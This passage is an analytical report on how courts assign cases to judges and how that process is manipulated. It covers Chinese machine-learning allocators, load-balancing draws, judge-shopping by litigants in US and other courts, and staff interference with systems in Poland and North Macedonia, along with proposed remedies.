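The main evidence comparing random assignment with machine learning comes from China. China Justice Observer's *How Does the Chinese Court Decide Which Judge Will Hear Your Case?* (2019) describes how courts there long left assignment to their own staff. The Supreme People's Court then pushed for automation, partly to reduce judge shopping. Zuo found from government procurement contracts that, between 2014 and 2020, eight provinces bought random assignment systems and 18 bought machine learning systems.

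Zuo then analysed 66 million published case documents. The study compares courts before and after the switch with courts in provinces that had not yet bought the same kind of system but later did. Its performance index combines the number of cases a court processed, how often parties appealed and how often higher courts reversed the result. Its effort index combines the length of the judgments and the legal provisions they cite. Both indices are measured in standard deviations.

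| Change after the switch | Random assignment | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Performance index | −0.054 | +0.025 (not significant) |
| Effort index | −0.114 | −0.010 (not significant) |

Both declines under random assignment are small. The drop in performance came mainly from about six more appeals per court division per quarter. Judgments became about 47 characters shorter and cited roughly one fewer legal provision for every ten cases.

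This is probably because experienced judges received slightly more complex cases under manual assignment, and random assignment removed this link. Machine learning only weakened it. Zuo concludes that the learned systems largely mirrored the manual assignments in their training data.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. Zuo points out that parties may appeal more because they have come to trust the higher courts, and the drop in effort faded as judges got used to their new mix of cases. Eight provinces is also a small sample for this comparison, especially since the comparison group shrinks as each one adopts a system. The learned systems showed no significant change, but that doesn't prove that nothing changed. Zuo labels the March 2025 draft preliminary and incomplete, so the figures may change. The abstract on Zuo's research page, *Working Papers*, gives no effect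 sizes and refers only to "modest declines" under random assignment.

Even if the figures hold up, they only weakly support learned matching. The learned systems did no better than the staff they replaced. They avoided a small loss that a random draw causes, but a court could probably avoid much of that loss by publishing a category for complex cases and drawing among experienced judges within it.

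### What a copy of past assignments contains

Zuo measures a case's complexity by the number of litigants, the share of them that are companies, the sum in dispute and the number of legal claims. A system that sends complex cases to experienced judges therefore also sends cases involving companies and large sums to particular judges. These facts help predict who will win, so the allocation isn't neutral unless the court publishes the complexity groups and draws the judge at random within each group.

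The average effect was small. Before the switch, a judge one standard deviation above the mean on any trait Zuo measured received cases that differed in complexity from the average judge's by less than 0.1 standard deviations. But an average can miss steering in a few valuable cases, as it would have in Moscow, and Zuo didn't test whether cases involving particular companies or law firms went to particular judges.

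Imitation also makes old favouritism harder to see. If the president of the eviction court had always given Zenith's claims to Dunn, someone could have asked the president why. A model trained on those assignments may keep sending Zenith's claims to Dunn without anyone having decided that it should. In China, Zuo could identify the types of algorithm that vendors used, but not the algorithms' settings, which are proprietary.

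Clean training data would not solve the problem if the measure of success favours one side. Suppose a court trains its model on neutral assignments and tells it to minimise appeals, a common sign of good judging. Dunn rules for the landlord in 80% of claims and Adler in 40%. Tenants appeal 5% of their losses, because few can afford it, while Zenith appeals 30% of its own and private owners appeal 10%. The expected appeal rates are:

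| Claims by | Before Dunn | Before Adler |
|---|---|---|
| Zenith | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10% | 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20% |
| Private owners | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6% | 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 10% = 8% |

If the two judges must take equal numbers of claims, and half the claims come from Zenith, the model gets the fewest appeals by sending all of Zenith's claims to Dunn and the private owners' claims to Adler. It has correctly learned that Zenith appeals when it loses and that tenants can rarely appeal. The result would be the same whichever judge decided more accurately.

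Better matching also tends to make workloads less even. *SMaRT*, the proposal for assigning mediators in Kenya, tests its methods in a simulation based on the records of about 2,100 mediators. Giving every case to the best mediator for its type and location produced the most settlements but ignored capacity. One version of the proposed method nearly matched that success rate and managed capacity considerably better.

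In the simulation, the chance of success is the sum of one number for the case and another for the mediator. A good mediator is therefore equally helpful in every case, and if all mediators had to take the same number of cases, it would hardly matter which mediator got which case. Nearly all the gain has to come from giving better mediators more work. Judges are also harder to assess than mediators, because a mediation succeeds when both sides agree, but there is no similar sign that a judgment was right.

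A court can still use a model to decide which judges qualify for each category in a stratified lottery like Samaha's, and then draw one of them at random. The model would affect the rules for a whole category before any case arrived and would never be given data about an individual case.

### Letting judges pick their cases

A different way to even out workloads is to move cases from busy courts to judges with spare time. Chen, He and Njogu (2025), in *Optimizing Judicial Efficiency*, propose a platform for this, the "Legal Uber App". It gives each case a score,

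score = α × age + β × urgency + γ × predicted difficulty,

where the court system sets the weights α, β and γ. A case's score rises the longer it waits, so judges should eventually take even unattractive ones. Judges earn points for the cases they take, which can bring scheduling preferences, training or awards, but no money.

The platform can assign cases in two ways. In the *greedy* version, a judge logs in, sees the waiting cases ranked by score, and claims one immediately. In the *batch* version, the platform collects cases over a period such as a day, judges bid the number of points they would want for each case, and the lowest bidder gets it. Chen and colleagues also suggest a variant in which the winner receives the second-lowest bid instead of their own, which normally encourages honest bids.

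Neither version is neutral, because judges can choose their cases. In the greedy version, Dunn could log in each morning and claim Zenith's cases. Under the formula in the proposal, the judge takes the highest-scoring case, which would prevent this, but the proposal's workflow description lets judges claim any case they feel able to handle. Even under the formula, a judge could wait to log in until the case they wanted was at the top.

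The auction is no better. Suppose three judges bid 12, 10 and 9 points for one of Zenith's claims. A fourth judge who wants to help Zenith can bid 0 and be certain to get it. In the basic version, that judge earns no points, so steering the case carries at least a small penalty. The second-price variant encourages honest bids from judges who care only about the work, but it removes this penalty by giving the fourth judge 9 points.

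Chen and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems. They expect judges to pick easy cases in the greedy version, warn that judges may chase points, and note that many countries require random, rotating or fixed assignment. Their safeguards include a record of every assignment, outside audits and the power to override the platform. But a record would show only that the judge had won the auction by the rules. The proposal is a design, and they call for pilot projects to test whether it reduces backlogs.

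Judges could share capacity, which is the platform's useful idea, by offering a number of hours or cases in a category instead of choosing cases. If 600 eviction claims are waiting in one court and judges elsewhere offer to take 150, a lottery can pick which claims move and which judge gets each one, so every claim has a 25% chance of moving. Tenants would need a way to attend remotely, and judges would have to know any local rules, so this suits some categories better than others.

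### Balancing loads without excluding judges

The hard cut-off in SLPS, which gives judges outside the pool no chance of being drawn, is one of several ways to balance loads. The table compares alternatives for the same ten judges and 500 cases of equal weight. The gaps are rough estimates, and the chances are for a typical draw, as calculated by someone who knows the loads.

| Rule | Gap between busiest and least busy judge | Lowest and highest chance of any judge |
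|---|---|---|
| Pool of the four lightest loads | usually 1 or 2 cases | 0% and 25% |
| Pool of the seven lightest loads | about 5 | 0% and 14% |
| Pool of four, but one draw in five includes everyone | about 3 | 2% and 22% |
| Odds that fall gradually as load rises | about 5 | 6% and 16% |
| One draw for every 23 cases | at most 1 | 9% and 13% |

Widening the pool is the simplest change. SLPS would have to replace both its cap of four and its rule limiting the pool to half the list, because half of ten judges is only five. A pool of seven would make guessing much harder, but it would still exclude the judges with the heaviest loads, so a judge in Nowak's position still could not be drawn for weeks.

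Giving every judge a minimum chance of selection solves that problem. If one draw in five, chosen at random, includes all ten judges, each judge has at least a 2% chance of getting any case. No litigant can then be certain of avoiding a particular judge. However, this adds work for whoever is already busiest. Nowak, for example, would have a 75% chance of getting at least one of the 69 cases that Nowak would otherwise have missed.

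Gradual odds avoid the cut-off entirely. The chance of drawing judge j, whose load is L_j, is

P(j) = e^(−L_j/τ) / (sum of e^(−L_k/τ) over all judges k),

where τ sets how strongly load matters. A very large τ gives a uniform draw, and a very small one nearly always picks the judge with the lightest load. With ten judges and equal weights, the typical gap settles at about 3.1 × √(τ/2) cases. The table uses τ = 5, which gives a gap of about 5. At τ = 20 the gap is about 10, and the best guess at the next judge is right only about 12% or 13% of the time. The court can therefore choose how much unevenness it will accept and calculate τ from that. The formula is harder to explain to the public than a pool, but a court could publish it together with a small table of examples.

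Batch draws do best in this comparison. The court collects 23 cases over about two weeks. Each judge will get two, and the three with the lightest loads will get a third. A lottery then decides which cases go to which judge. Someone who knows the loads can predict only who will get three cases, so their best guess at a case's judge is right 13% of the time instead of 10%.

Heavy cases need an extra rule. A judge who has just drawn a trial with a weight of 9 can take one case per batch instead of two for the next five or six batches. The judge's chance of getting a given case then falls to about 4% but never reaches zero.

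Allocating cases in batches delays the average case by about a week. Urgent applications can't wait that long and need a separate duty judge, whom litigants can predict if the court publishes the rota. A party might label an ordinary case urgent to reach that judge, so the duty judge should decide only the urgent request and leave the rest of the case for the next batch.

No rule can make the judge hard to predict in a court with two judges, because an observer can guess correctly half the time even under a uniform draw. SLPS allows odds of two to one in such a court to keep the judges' loads close. If the two judges decide cases very differently, adding judges from a neighbouring court to the pool helps more than any change to the odds.

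## Stopping litigants from choosing their judge

Litigants can often influence which judge hears their case without help from court staff. They can choose where or when to file, file several copies and keep one, link the case to an earlier one, or change its category. Each method exploits a different part of the allocation rule, so a court that blocks one may still be vulnerable to the others.

### Filing where one judge sits

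Nearly all of the 94 federal trial districts in the United States assign cases by some kind of random draw, according to Ganglmair and colleagues' study of patent suits in Waco. But many districts consist of several divisions, and the draw usually covers only the judges in the division where the plaintiff files. If a division has one judge, the plaintiff knows the result in advance. Courts don't always plan single-judge divisions, since a retirement can leave a division with only one judge.

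In 2019 Matthew Kacsmaryk became the only judge in the Amarillo division of the Northern District of Texas. Activist lawyers then filed suits over national policy in his court and won orders with nationwide effect, including one that suspended the approval of the abortion pill mifepristone. Ganglmair and colleagues describe similar filings in Monroe, Louisiana, and Lubbock, Texas.

By 2026 the federal government was also choosing its judges. In KERA News' *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O’Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* (2026), the New York Times reporter Mattathias Schwartz says the Trump administration attacks single judges who block its policies, yet brings its own cases to North Texas, where single judges rule in its favour.

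Companies filing for bankruptcy have used the method too. Six months before it filed, the Connecticut drug maker Purdue Pharma gave one of its units a new mailing address in White Plains, New York. This let Purdue file at a courthouse where only one judge, Robert Drain, heard commercial bankruptcies, according to Mondaq's *Attempting to Close the Shops*.

The obvious remedy is to assign each case at random among all the judges in the district, wherever the plaintiff files. When the Western District of Texas did this for Waco's patent suits, new filings fell by 71%. A less strict bill, introduced in Congress in 2023, would have capped any judge's chance of getting a particular case at 25%.

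### The Judicial Conference's guidance

In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the American federal courts, recommended drawing the judge from the whole district in suits that seek to block or compel enforcement of a state law throughout the state, or of a federal law throughout the country. *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in the District Courts* (Van Tatenhove, 2024) sets out the details on behalf of the responsible committee.

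For other civil cases, the guidance advises courts to avoid any practice that makes a case likely to go to a particular judge. A court can draw judges from across the district for all cases or for some types, or let the judge in a single-judge division share cases with judges elsewhere. It should also publish its assignment rules.

The committee anticipated that a plaintiff could get around the policy by filing a local dispute in a single-judge division and later adding a request to block a federal law everywhere. If the request comes within 30 days, or before significant steps in the case, the judge should send the case back for a district-wide draw. But a plaintiff who draws an unwanted judge in a two-judge division could add such a request just to get a new draw. In a large district, the second draw is unlikely to give the plaintiff any particular judge, but it will usually replace the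 first one.

The guidance isn't binding, because federal law lets each district court divide its own work. The judges of the Northern District of Texas discussed it that same month, and their chief judge told Congress that the consensus was to change nothing for now. In September 2026 the district was still assigning cases by division, and some divisions had only one judge. The guidance doesn't require courts to report whether they follow it, so it is hard to count how many do. Law360's *FTC Gender Care Suit Sparks Latest Judge-Shopping Debate* reports new concerns about judge-shopping over a suit that the Federal Trade Commission filed in a Texas district against a transgender health organisation.

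The law professor Josh Blackman objects that the policy does nothing about patent suits, although those suits prompted it. This is true of the district-wide rule, since few patent suits ask a court to block a law. The broader advice applies to patent cases, but it is easier to ignore. The guidance left out bankruptcy, which the Conference was still studying.

Some single-judge divisions serve rural areas where courthouses are very far apart, as ABA Journal's *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'* explains. That is a good reason to have them. If every case went into a district-wide draw, two Amarillo farmers arguing over a fence could get a judge in Dallas, more than 300 miles away. They would lose time and money even though neither was shopping for a judge.

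This argument is much weaker for the suits that cause the controversy. A national campaign group that wants to block a federal rule has little need for a judge who knows Amarillo. For this reason, the Conference limited its policy to cases whose effects go beyond the parties and the local community. A court can also draw the judge from the whole district and have the judge travel or hold hearings by video. This takes more of the judges' time but keeps the parties close to home.

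### Timing a filing to the queue

There is evidence that lawyers in American bankruptcy courts time their filings to influence who handles a case. When a consumer files for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, a trustee, usually a private lawyer, audits the debtor's finances and sells assets to repay creditors. Courts are supposed to assign trustees at random. *Manipulating Random Assignment*, by Morrison, Pang and Zytnick, compares the cases that trustees received in courts covering Chicago, Los Angeles and parts of New York. Random assignment would give all the trustees in a court a similar mix of cases, but in Chicago and New York the mixes differed substantially.

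Among debtors who filed without a lawyer, there was no imbalance between trustees. If the assignment software had been steering cases, the imbalance would probably have appeared in this group too. Morrison and colleagues conclude that lawyers timed their filings to get or avoid particular trustees. They found less of this in Los Angeles and attribute the difference to the assignment procedure there, which suggests that a court can reduce the problem by changing how it assigns cases.

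When some debtors avoid the strictest trustee, the harm falls mainly on debtors without lawyers, who are among the poorest Chapter 7 filers. Suppose ten trustees take 100 cases in turn, ten each, and ten of the debtors have no lawyer. If half of the other 90 avoid the strictest trustee's turns, that trustee's ten cases must come from the remaining 55 debtors. An unrepresented debtor's chance of getting that trustee then rises from 10% to about 18%.

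Larger sums are at stake in corporate bankruptcy. Under Chapter 11, a company keeps operating while it reorganises its debts, but a judge can convert the case to a Chapter 7 liquidation. Lenders whose loans are secured on the company's assets often prefer liquidation, while unsecured lenders usually recover more from a reorganisation. An unsecured lender therefore benefits from a judge who rarely converts cases.

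Hüther and Kleiner (2022), in *Are Judges Randomly Assigned to Chapter 11 Bankruptcy Cases?*, matched 568 corporate cases to hedge funds that had lent to the company. They calculated each judge's conversion rate over the previous three years and compared cases from the same district and year. When the fund's loan was unsecured, the judge's conversion rate was on average 3.3 percentage points lower than when the loan was secured. The average rate was 11%. The funds had lent before the court assigned a judge, which suggests that someone could predict or influence the assignment.

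The likely reason is that the courts balance workload. According to the Kelley School of Business, where Kleiner teaches, a judge who has just received a large case is less likely to get the next one. Suppose a court has four judges with conversion rates of 5%, 7%, 9% and 23%. A company that files on an ordinary day faces an average rate of 11%. If it files just after the judge with the 23% rate has taken a huge case and left the draw, the average is 7%. A fund that holds the company's unsecured debt can follow the public docket and urge the company to file that week.

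The allocation of small cases looked largely random in the same study. Small cases add little to a judge's load, so they do little to help predict the next allocation, and their parties rarely have the means to exploit such predictions.

The link between funds and judges is unlikely to be due to chance. In *Are Judges Randomly Assigned to Chapter 11 Bankruptcies?*, a commentary on the study, Sasha Indarte (2022) calculated that the result would remain statistically significant after correcting for more than 1,000 tests. The gap was also about twice as large when the fund had invested shortly before the filing. It is less clear how much of the gap comes from timing. When Hüther and Kleiner compared only cases filed at the same courthouse, the gap fell to 1.5 points, so more than half may come from the choice of courthouse.

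The measured effect of workload is also small. After receiving a case with debts of at least $10 million, a judge was about 7% less likely to get a new case the following week. In the example, this would lower the strictest judge's chance from 25% to about 23% and the average conversion rate by 0.3 points. For timing to explain the rest, the effect would have to be much stronger in some courts or after the very largest cases. Indarte also asks why companies would need a hedge fund to tell them when to file, since they usually prefer reorganisation too.

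Hüther and Kleiner found that large and small companies got judges with similar conversion rates, so a court that compared cases only by company size would have found nothing wrong.

### Batches and hidden loads

Batch draws make it much harder to time a filing to get a particular judge. If the court sets a cut-off, such as noon on Friday, a company that files earlier in the week doesn't know which other cases will be in the batch or how they will affect the judges' workloads.

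A bankrupt company may need permission to borrow money on the day it files, so a duty judge must decide the request before the draw for a permanent judge. In a large bankruptcy, those first decisions can shape the rest of the case. Levitin (2026), in *Amicus Curiae Brief of Professor Adam J. Levitin in Support of Petitioners*, describes loans whose strict deadlines a company can later cite as a reason not to move its case. The duty judge should therefore approve only what the company needs until the permanent judge takes over.

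Another option is to hide judges' loads. Hiding them helps when a judge's total is made up of many ordinary cases, since few people will count them all. It helps much less after a huge bankruptcy, because anyone can see from the docket which judge got it. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to detect manipulation. A reasonable compromise is to publish the rule at once and the loads a few months later.

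A better approach is to reduce the effect of one large case on who gets the next. After a big bankruptcy, the court can give the judge fewer small cases and leave the odds for big ones unchanged, but one judge may then get several huge cases in a short time. Hüther and Kleiner warn that this could affect decisions, since earlier research has found that being busy changes how judges rule. They also suggest appointing more judges. If one of four judges leaves the draw, each remaining judge's chance of getting the case rises from 25% to 33%, while with twelve judges it rises only from 8.3% to 9.1%.

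### Filing several copies

If a litigant can withdraw a case and file it again, every new filing is another draw. Suppose each draw has a chance p of producing the wanted judge. The chance of getting that judge at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k draws fail. With ten judges and five tries, the chance that at least one draw succeeds is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With four judges and three tries, it is 58%.

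| Chance per draw | 1 try | 3 tries | 5 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 1 in 4 | 25% | 58% | 76% | 94% |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% |

The 25% cap in the 2023 bill would therefore do little by itself to stop a litigant willing to file ten times. The last row also applies to a litigant who would accept five out of ten judges.

The formula assumes independent draws. A shuffled deck makes refiling more likely to succeed, because each judge comes up only once per deck. With a fresh deck of ten judges, a claimant who files five copies in a row has a 50% chance of getting the judge they want, and one who files ten is certain to.

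Refiling pays when

p × D > cost of another filing,

where D is how much more the case is worth before the wanted judge than before the current one. If the wanted judge would raise the chance of winning a €100,000 claim by 12 percentage points, D is €12,000. With ten judges, another draw is worth €1,200 on average, which is more than many courts charge to file a claim. In Moscow, plaintiffs reportedly paid the fee only for the copy they kept, so extra draws cost them almost nothing. Charging the full fee for every copy would help, but mainly against litigants with small claims.

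A better remedy is to send every refiled case to the judge who drew it first. The chance of getting the judge the claimant wants then stays at p, no matter how many copies they file. If several copies arrive together, the court draws one judge for all of them.

For this to work, the court has to recognise a refiled case. The program that checks for conflicts already has the parties' names, so it can look for matches without passing the names to the draw. But names alone aren't enough, because a campaign group can replace one member with another as the plaintiff, and a company can sue through a different subsidiary. The program should also compare the defendant, the law firm and the contract, property or decision in dispute, and a clerk should review the close matches. If the first judge has left or has a conflict, the court should draw again and record the reason.

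The rule works only within one court. A claimant who dislikes the draw may still be able to withdraw the case and file it in another district, unless the courts share their records.

### Claiming a related case

Courts often give related cases to one judge, who then has to learn the facts only once and is less likely to make conflicting rulings. But these cases are not assigned at random, so anyone who can get a case classed as related can choose its judge.

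Macfarlane (2014), in *The Danger of Nonrandom Case Assignment*, traced the effect of one such rule in the Southern District of New York. The rule let judges decide for themselves whether to accept a new case as related to one already on their docket. In 1999 Judge Shira Scheindlin drew a major case about stop-and-frisk, the police practice of stopping people in the street and searching them. Over the next 14 years, she received one landmark stop-and-frisk case after another, and in August 2013 she ordered sweeping changes to the city's policing.

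Macfarlane argues that the rule gave one trial judge control over a whole area of constitutional law, and let a judge with an interest in the subject choose cases about it. She also thinks the rule could end up hurting the plaintiffs, since a higher court might overturn a very broad ruling and leave them with fewer rights. Her article covers only one judge and one subject, so it can't show how common the problem is.

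The rule can be very valuable to a litigant who files many similar cases. Suppose an insurer expects to bring ten such suits in a court with four judges and wants one of them in particular. With ordinary draws, it would get that judge for 2.5 suits on average. If it can decide whether to claim that suits are related, it can file them one at a time until it draws the wanted judge, then claim that all the rest are related to that one. On average, the wanted judge will hear

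10 − (0.75 + 0.75² + ... + 0.75^10) ≈ 7.2

of the ten suits.

The advantage disappears if the court applies the rule whether or not a party asks for it. All ten suits then go to the judge who drew the first, and the average is 2.5 again. Because the insurer gets the wanted judge for all ten or for none, the first draw matters far more, and the court has to protect it against refiling.

The definition of "related" should also be narrow. Ten claims from the same accident are related, but ten unconnected claims about the same police tactic are not, even if they raise similar legal questions. Macfarlane proposes making random assignment the default, publishing every decision about related cases and letting the parties challenge it. It would help to have a different judge decide whether the cases are related.

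### Choosing the category

Litigants, like clerks, can use a false label to influence which judge gets a case. In the eviction court, Zenith could file an eviction as a commercial lease dispute and be certain of getting Costa or Dunn. This would take less effort than padding a file to change its complexity score.

The court should check labels before the draw, and drawing cases in weekly batches gives staff time to do so. If the court finds a wrong label only after the draw and leaves the case with Costa, Zenith gets the judge it wanted. If it draws again, a claimant who got an unwanted judge can point out its own mistake to get another try.

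When very few judges hear a category of cases, litigants can still choose a court for its judges. Since 2018 the bankruptcy court for the Southern District of Texas has sent all large, complex Chapter 11 cases to one of two judges. Marvin Isgur, one of the two, said the aim was to stop companies from choosing a judge by choosing a courthouse, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Texas Bankruptcy Court Sticks to Judge Practice Others Banished* (2024). But companies that like both judges can still file there and be sure of getting one they like. Levitin reports that since 2018, 43% of American Chapter 11 cases with debts above $1 billion have gone to this district.

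Other courts now choose judges at random from a wider pool. Since December 2021, the bankruptcy court for the Southern District of New York has assigned its largest cases at random among all nine of its judges, whichever courthouse receives them (Herrick, *SDNY Changes Its Judge Assignment Rules for Major Chapter 11 Cases*, 2021). The Eastern District of Virginia also began assigning large cases at random, and its major filings then fell steeply. Part of the fall may have happened because a judge there had also limited lawyers' fees in one case to local rates.

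Lawyers for bankrupt companies defend small panels because they want the best judges for the hardest cases. They also say free choice of court helps companies preserve value for creditors. Indarte makes a related point about hedge funds, that steering cases to other judges might be efficient, though unfair, because judges sometimes liquidate companies that creditors would do better to keep alive.

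Even if that is true in some cases, only companies and creditors with good advice benefit, and the other side is worse off. Levitin argues that creditors who expect a biased judge settle for less and stop raising objections. A court can keep most of the expertise by training more judges for the panel and assigning cases among them at random.

A court that adopts random assignment on its own may lose its large cases to one that doesn't. Some academics and the LSTA, a trade association for the American loan market, therefore support a proposal that the Judicial Conference recommend random assignment for all complex bankruptcies.

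### Half of New Jersey's large bankruptcies

New Jersey's bankruptcy court is a striking recent example of uneven assignment. Levitin counted 78 Chapter 11 cases there since 2018 with debts of at least $10 million. The court has nine judges, so an equal share would be 11%, but one judge, Michael Kaplan, received 26%. He received 9% of the cases with debts below $100 million and 50% of the larger ones.

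By these percentages, Kaplan received about 16 of the 32 larger cases and 4 of the 46 smaller ones. If the court had assigned cases uniformly at random among its nine judges, the chance of any judge getting half of the larger cases would have been less than one in a million.

The court assigns cases by region, but this doesn't explain the pattern either. Kaplan, who sits in Trenton, received 80% of the larger cases that went to judges there, or about 16 of 20. Even if Trenton had only two judges, a fair draw would give one of them at least that many cases about 1% of the time.

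Levitin says he is not alleging impropriety, and the numbers don't point to any particular explanation. Kaplan said in 2023 that the court does not assign large cases at random. The court may be giving them to an experienced judge on purpose, but it hasn't published how it decides. Levitin wrote the brief supporting creditors who wanted a case moved out of New Jersey, though his figures come from a commercial database.

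That case concerned Multi-Color, an Atlanta label maker. In December 2025 one of its subsidiaries opened a bank account in Englewood Cliffs, New Jersey. The parent company put money into it in January 2026, and the group filed for bankruptcy in the state 16 days later. Under the local rules, the account's location pointed to the court's Newark division, which has four judges, but the case went to Kaplan in Trenton. He ruled that the account was enough for the company to file in New Jersey.

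The creditors asked a federal appeals court for a writ of mandamus, an order a higher court can use to correct a lower one in exceptional cases. The appeals court refused in a one-line order without reasons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Multi-Color Creditors Lose Fight to Quickly Dismiss Bankruptcy* (2026). The petition was about where the company could file, so the refusal doesn't settle whether the court had assigned the case properly. Bloomberg Law's *Multi-Color Bankruptcy Brought Judge's Mediation to Key Issues* reports that Multi-Color won approval to leave bankruptcy three weeks later, on 16 April.

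## Preventing interference by court staff and operators

Unlike litigants, who can only guess how a draw will go, court staff and software operators control its inputs. They decide which judges count as present, how much load each one carries and when a draw runs. A random number generator can work perfectly and still select the judge someone wanted if that person has already removed the other judges from the list.

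### The switches around the Polish draw

SLPS shows how many such settings an ordinary system has, because the ministry's documentation on gov.pl describes them one by one. Besides the option for judges who are building up a caseload, staff or operators can change the following:

| Setting | Effect on the next case | Effect on later cases |
|---|---|---|
| "Exclude from the draw" slider, for all cases or one category | removes the judge | removes the judge until someone moves it back |
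| Exclusion from one particular case | removes the judge | none, and one type expires after a single draw |
| Absence of more than three working days | removes the judge, unless staff mark the judge or the case as exempt | makes each new case count for more |
| Suspended intake | removes the judge from the category | lasts for the period entered |
| Allocation share | usually none, but zero removes the judge, and with only two judges the ratio of their shares can change the odds | halving it doubles the load from each case |
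| One-off load | moves the judge up or down the list | lasts until other judges' loads catch up |
| Case weight | none | a heavier case keeps the judge out for longer |
| Quota for a judge seconded under a special rule | guarantees a place in the pool | the cases add no load, so the place is safe until the quota is full |

Suppose the eviction court used SLPS. Adler has a load of 20, Brandt 21, Costa 22 and Dunn 23. With four judges, the pool is the two with the lightest loads, so the next claim goes to Adler or Brandt, who often side with tenants. A clerk who wants to help Zenith moves the slider for both of them just before the draw, which leaves only Costa and Dunn. The software picks one of them with odds of two to one, and the clerk moves the sliders back. The random numbers are genuine and the program follows every rule, but Zenith is certain to get a judge who usually sides with landlords.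 Adler and Brandt each miss a single draw, so their yearly totals barely change.

A one-off load adjustment is less certain to work but looks more like routine bookkeeping. If the clerk takes four points off Dunn's load, Dunn moves to the top of the list and has a 50% chance at the next claim instead of none. Changing case weights works more slowly, because raising a claim's weight before its draw only keeps whoever gets the claim out of later draws, as Nowak's heavy case did.

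People who run the servers could interfere in other ways. The pool's maximum size of four is a value in a configuration file. If an operator changed it to one, in most divisions every case would go to the judge with the lightest load, even though the program would still generate random numbers. SLPS divides one of these numbers by the size of the pool and adds one to the remainder to get the chosen judge's position. It stores the number, so an auditor can repeat the division. But the auditor can't tell from the number alone whether the generator produced it on the first attempt or the fifth.

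### Who controls the settings

The "Exclude from the draw" slider is in the menu for managing a division, which suggests that people in the division can use it. The ministry published its first description of the algorithm after a four-year lawsuit, and Jan Żankowski, an engineer, reviewed it for the group that had sued. In Moje Państwo Foundation's *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021), he asks who manages the slider and under what rules. He also warns that someone could repeat a draw until it chose the judge they wanted, or secretly change the code on the ministry's computer. Publishing the source code would not rule out such a change, because nobody outside could check that the ministry was running the same code.

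These are possibilities, and Żankowski doesn't allege that anyone has used them. The foundation also mentions press reports that SLPS gave several politically sensitive trials of one person to the same judge. The reports alone are weak evidence of steering. If 200 defendants each have two cases in a division with ten judges, a uniform draw will give about 20 of them the same judge twice, and journalists are likely to notice any who are famous. Telling coincidence from steering would require the records of all draws, which the foundation was also suing for in 2021.

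Poland's state auditor, NIK, has reviewed the preparation, delivery and cost of SLPS and three other court IT projects, and whether they met their goals. But a system can meet all its goals and still let a clerk exclude a judge for one afternoon. An auditor has to go through the changes to the settings to find such an exclusion.

### Forty cases in Skopje

Prosecutors in North Macedonia brought a criminal case over this kind of interference. The criminal court in Skopje used a system called ACCMIS to assign cases automatically. According to the prosecutors' statement, reported by the news site Meta.mk, the court's president, Vladimir Panchevski, told clerks with access to the system to assign certain cases by hand to judges he named. The clerks allegedly did so outside the hours when the court received new cases. The prosecutors said some of his orders were oral and others carried his initials.

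Meta.mk reported after the first verdict that the charges covered at least 40 cases between 2013 and 2016. Most of these cases came from the prosecutors for organised crime and corruption. A court in Veles sentenced Panchevski to three and a half years in prison, and an appeal court reduced this to two and a half.

Within two weeks of Panchevski beginning his sentence on 3 February 2022, the Supreme Court overturned the verdict and sent the case back for trial, according to MIA's *Criminal Court ex-president Vladimir Panchevski to be released from prison* (2022). The overturned verdicts are therefore not proof that he manipulated the system. Panchevski had called the case a politically motivated show trial. Republika's *Judge who defied the Zaev regime sentenced*, which takes his side, adds that he had opposed the use of illegal wiretaps against the prime minister's opponents.

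The alleged method is still worth planning for because it bypasses the random draw. An auditor who checked every ACCMIS draw would have found nothing wrong, since these 40 cases never went through one. Forty cases in almost four years would also hardly change a large court's workload figures. But manual assignments outside filing hours leave an unusual pattern of time stamps, and a case with a judge but no draw is easy to find by comparing the list of assigned cases with the list of draws.

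### Choosing two judges out of three

The minister publicly made the most important change to allocation in Poland since SLPS began. On 30 September 2025, Waldemar Żurek signed the ordinance under which SLPS draws only the first judge of a three-judge panel and the court's president fills the other two seats. The government's reason was that the old method put judges on several panels at once and delayed cases.

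Critics see a political motive. The minister appoints the presidents of the ordinary courts, and Żurek had replaced 25 of them by 15 September, according to *Polish Government ends random selection of judges for court cases*, a Brussels Signal report hostile to the change. It quotes an association of judges close to the former government, which says that allies of a president chosen by the minister will now form the majority on every panel. Zbigniew Ziobro, the previous government's justice minister, accused Żurek of wanting trusted people to decide the verdicts. *Suwerenność narodu vs. liberalna jurystokracja* (2025), a Polish polemic against the government, treats the change as the abolition of random allocation and discusses it alongside the manipulation of criminal panels.

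The word "abolition" overstates the change, since the software still draws the judge who prepares the case. The serious dispute is over how much choice court presidents have in picking the other two judges. Brussels Signal calls their power discretionary, while Żurek has said that presidents must follow rules they set after consulting a board of the court. Suppose five of a court's ten judges favour one side. A random panel of three then has a 50% chance of a majority for that side. A president who can pick two judges for each case can raise this to 100%, whoever the software draws first. If the president must instead publish the panels in January and keep them all year, the chance depends on the draw again, although the president could still influence who sits on each panel.

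A fixed list of panels would also address Żurek's complaint about scheduling. If each judge belonged to only one panel, the draw of the first judge would determine the other two, and nobody would sit on several panels. But one judge's illness would then hold up the whole panel, so the list would need named substitutes in a fixed order.

The critics' own side had a similar problem. Brussels Signal describes the 2018 system as transparent and as a check on court presidents, but the ministry that introduced it ran the software and for years resisted publishing the algorithm. The court rules are an ordinance, which a minister can change without a vote in parliament, so a rule that binds whoever is in power would have to be in a statute. *Rozporządzenie Ministra Sprawiedliwości z dnia 17 lipca 2026 r. zmieniające rozporządzenie* (2026), published in Poland's official journal, Dziennik Ustaw, is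 one in a series of amendments to these rules since 2024.

### India's planned allocator

In India's Supreme Court, the Chief Justice, as "master of the roster", decides which bench, or group of judges, hears which cases. The court's office, the registry, lists new cases before the benches. In February 2026, Chief Justice Surya Kant's bench was hearing a challenge to a state anti-gang law when the state pointed out that three judges had dismissed a nearly identical petition in 2022. Kant announced an investigation of the registry and complained that some officials had worked there for 20 to 30 years, according to Moneylife's *CJI Surya Kant Orders Deep Probe into Supreme Court Registry Functioning* (2026).

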